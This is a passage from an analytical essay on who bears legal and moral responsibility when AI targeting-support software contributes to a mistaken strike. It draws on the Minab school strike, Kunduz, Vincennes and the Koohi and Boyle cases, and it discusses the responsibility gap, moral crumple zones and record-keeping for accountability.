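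For a fixed site, a commander can order that a target stay off the strike list until a named reviewer approves it, so that a missed deadline does not count as approval. The reviewer should be able to refuse because the evidence is too old, without proving that the site is civilian. A commander who overrules the reviewer should have to record the reason. This rule would not suit a battery facing an approaching missile. Its crew needs instructions, agreed in advance, for what to do when the evidence is incomplete.

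If reviewers reject 1 per cent of recommendations, the software may be very good or the reviewers may be approving almost anything, so the rejection rate alone does not show whether review works. Trainers can find out by putting known wrong targets into a practice list. If the list contains 40 wrong targets and reviewers reject only ten of them, they are missing three quarters of the errors. Trainers can then repeat the exercise with more time, a newer picture or a clearer screen, and see which change helps reviewers catch more.

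## Assigning responsibility for a wrong recommendation

After a real strike on the vegetable market, the traders' families will want to know who is responsible for the deaths. Answering them means deciding, by separate tests, whether the state broke the laws of war, whether the commander took the care those laws require, whether anyone committed a crime or neglected a military duty, whether the software's maker is liable, and who compensates the families. The answers can differ, so the army may have broken the law even if the strike was a mistake.

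### Feasible precautions

A 1907 Hague convention that the United States has joined makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do. Lawyers can therefore attribute the market strike to the state without first working out which officer or program was at fault, though they still have to show that the strike broke a rule.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks it. Just Security interprets the rule as objective, meaning the target must in fact be military, but notes that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, doubts that an honest mistake violates distinction.

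Agreement is closer on the rule of precaution, which requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that sets out this rule, but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions as customary law. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time and information available. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to decide about an approaching aircraft. The market would still have been there the next day, so its attackers could easily have spent 20 minutes getting a newer picture.

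Which precautions are feasible also depends on rank. An analyst can't order new satellite images of a whole country, but a senior commander often can. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) cites commentators who conclude that the duty to gather information can extend to the highest levels of command. But it also quotes the Pentagon's law of war manual, which says that poor military judgement does not by itself violate the duty to take precautions.

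Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that commanders who rely on decision-support software must assess its reliability as well as the target. This seems reasonable, since commanders already have to judge how far to trust an informant or an intelligence agency. But a battalion commander can't test a model on 3,000 sites, so in practice the people who release the software would have to test it and tell him its error rate and which checks it does not make.

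No treaty specifically covers software that recommends targets. The UN talks that continued in 2026 concern autonomous weapons, so most decision-support software remains subject only to general rules.

### When a mistake becomes a crime

Many violations of the laws of war are not war crimes. For example, Rona points out that the Third Geneva Convention entitles prisoners of war to musical instruments, yet no war crimes law appears to punish an army that refuses them. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, also does not list a failure to take precautions as a separate crime. Rona helped draft the document that defines the court's crimes in detail, and he writes that the drafters deliberately left this failure out because they considered the standard too vague.

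A prosecutor therefore has to establish what a particular person knew and intended. An officer who knows that the compound is a market and orders the strike anyway acts with intent. An officer who knows of a substantial risk that it is a market, and takes that risk without justification, is reckless. An officer who fails to consider how old the database entry is, when a careful officer would, is negligent.

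A war crime generally requires more than negligence, but lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough or the act must be intentional. According to Kumar, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia both count recklessness as a form of wilfulness. American military lawyers usually take "wilfully" to mean deliberately. According to Just Security, the Rome Statute also requires intent and knowledge, and even gross negligence would not be enough. But failed checks can still be evidence of a person's state of mind, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*.

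Long target lists make recklessness harder to judge. Suppose a commander knows that 0.5 per cent of old entries now describe civilian sites, and approves 1,000 of them without checking. The risk for any one target is one in 200, which he might call small, but he should expect about five civilian sites among the 1,000, and the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent. A court would have to decide which of these risks he knowingly took.

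A superior can also be guilty of crimes that his subordinates commit. According to Just Security, this would require proof that a commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The Rome Statute applies that wording only to civilian superiors; for military commanders, it is enough that they "should have known". Both standards require a crime by a subordinate, so if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, he is not liable under this rule, even if he ran the operation badly.

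American law is also open to interpretation. Rona thinks that failing to take precautions can be a crime under the US War Crimes Act, because the act incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings. The rule does not list schools, but he argues that a school can count as a building devoted to religion, art or science. Just Security gives a narrower reading, in which the act covers murder, mutilation and intentional serious injury, with an exception for collateral damage. Rona's reading is possible but would require a court to stretch the text.

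Military discipline has a lower threshold. Under Article 92 of the American military code, a service member commits dereliction if he wilfully or negligently fails to perform a duty that he knew or should have known about. Prosecutors don't have to prove that he meant to hit a market, but they do have to identify a specific duty, which is harder when a check is optional, as target vetting is under American doctrine. Article 92 covers only people subject to military law, so a civilian who failed to update the database would normally face dismissal or a reprimand instead.

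### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) assumes that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control it, which includes being able to predict it. A learning machine develops rules that nobody wrote, and it may change them during use. Neither its maker nor its operator can then fully predict or control its behaviour, so Matthias concludes that it would be unfair to hold either responsible. He argues that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

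Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose wrongly, and they could not foresee everything it would learn. The commander who sent it did not control its choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each killing, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

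The argument is weaker for decision support because a person approves each strike and the model is usually frozen. Before that approval, people also decide which labels to train on, whether to release the new version, where to use it, and how long an analyst has to check the model's advice.

The argument also assumes that responsibility requires more foresight than it normally does. A drug company can't predict which patient will have a dangerous reaction, but it can measure how many do and must decide whether to sell the drug. Developers could not foresee that their detector would mistake these farmers' trucks for military ones. But if it wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian trucks, they can expect about 49 such errors in a district with 980 civilian trucks. Anyone who knows that figure and releases the detector without requiring further checks is responsible for taking that risk.

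These replies don't close the gap entirely. Suppose developers tested a system thoroughly, commanders gave reviewers enough time, and the reviewers checked every target against a current picture, but one strike still hit a market that had been a depot the day before. There may be nobody to blame. The state would answer for the strike as an act of its forces, although it might not have broken any rule under the American view of distinction. It could still choose to pay the victims' families.

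The gap is wider for an AI agent that stores its own notes, because it may have written things that nobody knows about. But people chose to let it keep notes and decided how often to inspect or clear them.

A more common difficulty is that many people each contribute a little to an error. At the market, one official left the entry unchanged for ten years, a developer accepted a weak test, and a commander asked for 200 targets in a shift. Rona worries that people who share responsibility this way have less reason to prevent mistakes than one person who knows he will have to answer for them.

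The blame may then fall on whoever was closest to the last decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, M. C. Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure he had little control over, protecting the technology's reputation. The analyst who approved the market strike had less than two and a half minutes and no evidence that contradicted the database. Blaming him because "a human made the final decision" would fill the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow discuss, but it would create the unfairness that Elish describes. Such blame is fair only if he had enough time, independent evidence and the authority to refuse.

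### Kunduz and other known errors

The Kunduz case shows how an armed force can admit breaking the laws of war but deny that anyone committed a war crime. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), a draft paper by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, puts the death toll at 42 and reports that General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, told the Senate that the strike was a mistake.

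The crew was looking for a nearby building that the Taliban had captured. Campbell explained that the aircraft had moved off course because of a missile threat. When the crew entered the correct coordinates, he said, the aircraft's targeting system pointed to an empty field. The crew searched for a building that fitted the description they had heard and settled on the hospital. After the aircraft returned to its original course, the system pointed to the right building, but the crew stayed with the hospital. They had taken off in a hurry without a list of protected sites. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched a site on the no-strike list.

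The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. According to Kumar, its investigation found that some personnel had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The investigators did not call the strike a war crime because they reserved that term for intentional acts. If recklessness had been enough for a war crime, they would also have needed to ask who knew that the crew might be attacking the wrong building.

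The table compares Kunduz with other errors discussed here.

| Error | Inquiry | Discipline | Payment | Change to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 (290 killed) | Navy-led investigation, published in part | None; the captain later received a medal for his time in command | $61.8 million for 248 Iranian victims, in 1996 | Changes to displays, and psychological testing for operators |
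| Belgrade embassy, 1999 (three killed) | CIA and Pentagon reviews | CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six | $4.5 million for the dead and injured; $28 million for the building | New procedures for updating lists of protected sites |
| Patriot, 2003 (three killed) | American and British inquiries | None publicly reported | None publicly reported | Recommended changes to software, displays and training |
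| Kunduz, 2015 (42 killed) | Military investigation, published with redactions | 16 people, no criminal charges | $6,000 for each death, $3,000 for each injury; $5.7 million for a new hospital | Protected sites loaded onto aircraft before take-off |
| Kabul, 2021 (ten killed) | Air Force inspector general's review | None | Condolence payments offered | The 2022 civilian harm plan, much of which the Pentagon cut in 2025 |

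Punishment was not proportional to the number of deaths. The Belgrade and Patriot errors together killed six people, and the only known penalties were for Belgrade. Nobody was punished for the Vincennes error, which killed 290. One likely reason is that the CIA could trace the Belgrade error to specific bad office work by its own staff, while the Vincennes crew made their mistakes in a few minutes during a battle.

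The size of a payment seems to depend on who demands it. The settlement for Flight 655 averaged about $249,000 for each Iranian victim, roughly 40 times what the military paid for a death at Kunduz. Iran had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, but no government pressed such a case for the families at Kunduz. The United States made both payments without accepting legal liability. Kumar distinguishes such *ex gratia* payments from reparation, which a state owes when it has broken the law and which should include adequate compensation for the loss.

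These cases also show that a system can improve without anyone being punished, and that punishing someone does not guarantee the problem will stay fixed. The CIA dismissed an officer after the Belgrade embassy bombing, but 21 years later auditors found long-standing deficiencies in the main target database.

### Suing the maker

Families of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that built the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims. American law lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but not for the military's combat activities in time of war. The judges applied this exception to the undeclared conflict in the Persian Gulf and held that it covered mistaken targets as well as intended ones. They rejected the claims against the companies because making a weapon's manufacturer liable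 to people the military attacked would bring back the duty of care that Congress had excluded.

The families would therefore have lost even if they had proved that Aegis was defective. The traders' families would probably face the same obstacle in an American court if an American force had bombed the market.

Makers have a further defence that can also apply outside combat. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine co-pilot, drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. His father sued the manufacturer, claiming among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment followed them, and the supplier warned the government about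 dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

Machine learning makes these conditions harder to apply. A contract may require only that a detector find 90 per cent of military trucks. If the detector meets that target but mistakes farmers' trucks for military ones, the government will have approved a performance figure without considering the feature that caused the error. A court might find that approval too vague to protect the maker. The maker would have a stronger defence if military staff had chosen the training pictures, examined the results on civilian trucks and approved the release.

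The duty to warn also covers only dangers that the supplier knows about, so a company that never tests its detector on civilian trucks does not have to disclose the errors those tests would have revealed. A government can correct this by requiring in the contract that the supplier run the tests and report every failure.

The *Boyle* conditions can help examine the dispute about Maven, although Iranian families would probably lose under *Koohi* in any case. Palantir denies responsibility for the data in Maven, but some users expected the software to flag old information. The Los Angeles Times reports that former senior military officials now work for Palantir, some of them with high-level clearances inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. An investigator could ask whether company staff there noticed the users' misunderstanding and whether they warned anyone.

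The contract can settle who had to maintain the data, who pays for a correction, and whether Palantir delivered what it promised. But the United States cannot use it to transfer its duty to verify targets. Even if Palantir had promised to check every entry, commanders would still have needed a good reason to rely on those checks.

### The UN findings on Minab

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The Human Rights Council had created the mission, led by Sara Hossain, in 2022 to investigate abuses in Iran. In the same report, the mission accused the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity during their crackdown on protests.

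The mission first had to establish who fired. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, notes that the United States was the only country in the war using Tomahawk missiles. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission then found that the school was a clearly identifiable civilian building with no sign of military use, and that the United States had failed to update its intelligence and confirm the target. The mission considered this more than negligence because the attackers were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

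*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the advocacy site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". It also says that the United States intentionally targeted the school building. This is consistent with recklessness, because the missiles hit the intended building but the mission did not find that the attackers knew it was a school.

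The mission makes a strong case that the attack breached the duty to take precautions. The school had been visibly separate from the naval base for about ten years, and the attack had taken weeks to plan. More than 100 US-based experts in international law reached a similar view in April. In a statement that Kumar quotes, they called the strike a likely violation and said it could be a war crime if the people responsible were reckless.

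The finding on recklessness is harder to assess. The mission said "the US" was aware of the risk, but a criminal court would need to know who knew of it and what that person had been told. The most relevant public evidence is CNN's report that senior commanders overrode warnings about old records. It appeared after Just Security had argued that a commander was unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had warned him about this particular error. A general warning would show only that the commanders knew some entries were old. The case against them would be much stronger if they had been warned about the Minab site specifically or told how many entries were likely to be wrong.

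The mission also reportedly found that the United States had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas American officials emphasise the outdated database entry. Both accounts could be true if the intelligence placed the commander somewhere on the naval base, which the database still listed as including the school.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission cannot convict anyone. Rona explains that the International Criminal Court also lacks jurisdiction because neither Iran nor the United States has joined it. He thinks a future American administration could still prosecute, because the War Crimes Act allows the death penalty for crimes that cause death, so no time limit applies. Other countries might prosecute suspects who travel abroad. He considers people who set unlawful policies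 more exposed to prosecution than junior personnel, who would generally be liable only if they knew their orders were unlawful or the orders were plainly unlawful.

### The American response and the withheld report

Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The Defense Department declined to comment on the findings. A senior administration official told the Los Angeles Times that the United States "does not target civilians", which denies intent but not recklessness.

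Officials have also been unclear about whether American forces fired the missiles. In March, Rona wrote that the Pentagon had conceded responsibility, but the United States had still not publicly accepted it in September. Admiral Cooper came closest to doing so in May, when he said that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. A month later, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

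The inquiry's format may limit what it can settle. It began as an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation, in which a commander appoints an officer to establish facts and recommend action. The general in charge comes from outside the chain of command involved, which gives him some independence. But Kumar doubts that such an inquiry will consider whether anyone committed a war crime, because earlier inquiries into American strikes, from Belgrade to Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, did not.

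Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October 2026, The Straits Times reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, though the timing was not final. There is no public sign that the Pentagon released it in the weeks after the vote.

Congress has considered forcing disclosure. Representative Sara Jacobs's provision in the House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft would also compel the release of the Minab report and other investigations into civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a final text in mid-October.

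The House wording could let the Pentagon delay the report, because the 30 days would not begin until the Pentagon declared the report complete, and it has kept saying that the investigation is ongoing. A fixed calendar date would be harder to avoid. The provision also sends the report to a committee, which might receive a classified version that the public and the victims' families never see. In July, senators asked for an unclassified version and a plan of specific corrective actions. The plan would also help assign responsibility, because someone would have to answer if the Pentagon promised a correction and did not make it.

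### Records that make responsibility traceable

Investigators can assign responsibility fairly only if they know who made each decision that led to the strike. Suppose a developer adds 2,000 pictures of trucks to a model's training data, and a tester finds that the new version now mistakes ambulances for military vehicles. A colonel reads the test report and releases the version anyway. A month later, an analyst accepts one of its recommendations, and the strike hits an ambulance. If the log contains only the analyst's approval, he will appear responsible. With a complete record, investigators would start by examining the colonel's decision and whether he told the analysts about the fault.

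The table lists the main records and the questions they help to answer.

| Record | Question about responsibility |
|---|---|
| Who was assigned to the database entry, who last reviewed it, and every remark about it | Did someone neglect a duty to update it? |
| The exact software version, its training data and its known test failures | Could developers or testers have foreseen the error? |
| Who approved the release, and under what restrictions | Did someone accept a known fault, or did someone else use the system outside its limits? |
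| The contract and the release notice | Which checks did the maker promise, and what did it warn about? |
| Who relied on the recommendation, what that person saw, and for how long | Could this person reasonably have caught the error? |
| Each warning shown to a commander, and the reason for overruling it | Was the commander reckless, negligent or misinformed? |

*The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) adds that an inquiry should examine mission records, photographs and video, and establish exactly which munition was used and how its fuse was set, using all available information, classified or not.

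If a junior officer must sign every release but has no power to delay one, the army has only chosen in advance whom to blame. The person named as responsible should be able to refuse a release, and should have seen the test results before signing.

### Candid inquiries and punishment

People who fear punishment have good reason to say little, but engineers may need their accounts to correct a system. Suppose that 20 analysts regularly approve old entries without looking at a picture. If an investigator who can punish them asks, perhaps two will admit it, and he may conclude that only two people broke the rules. If another investigator promises to use their answers only to improve safety, perhaps 15 will admit it. She can then tell the commander that most analysts skip the check because they don't have enough time.

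The US Air Force runs two separate inquiries after serious aircraft accidents. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality and use what they say to prevent another accident. A different board gathers evidence that the Air Force can publish or use in legal proceedings, and it does not receive the confidential statements. An army could investigate errors involving targeting software in the same way, as long as both inquiries received the logs, video and test results. Otherwise officials could hide evidence by giving it to the safety investigators first.

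The promise should not protect people who caused harm deliberately or recklessly. This exception is hard to apply because proving recklessness depends on what someone knew, and that person may be the only one who can say. A log of the warnings they received would make the legal inquiry less dependent on a confession.

The Army's recent inquiry into where it sent its own soldiers shows what can happen without a separate legal inquiry. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American reservists at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Soldiers said they had seen intelligence before the war that the site was on an Iranian target list, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The Army's nearly 400-page report concluded that "every effort" had been made to prevent deaths. No public account links software to the decision to send the reservists there.

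The investigation into the drone attack recommended no discipline. WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* reports that an official told the Associated Press the investigation was meant to establish facts and circumstances, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of investigation. It was unclear whether the Army would open one. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, has asked Congress for an outside investigation, and several families were frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability. An inquiry that does not look for misconduct can still help prevent another attack, but the Army cannot fairly cite the lack of misconduct findings to clear the officers who chose the site.
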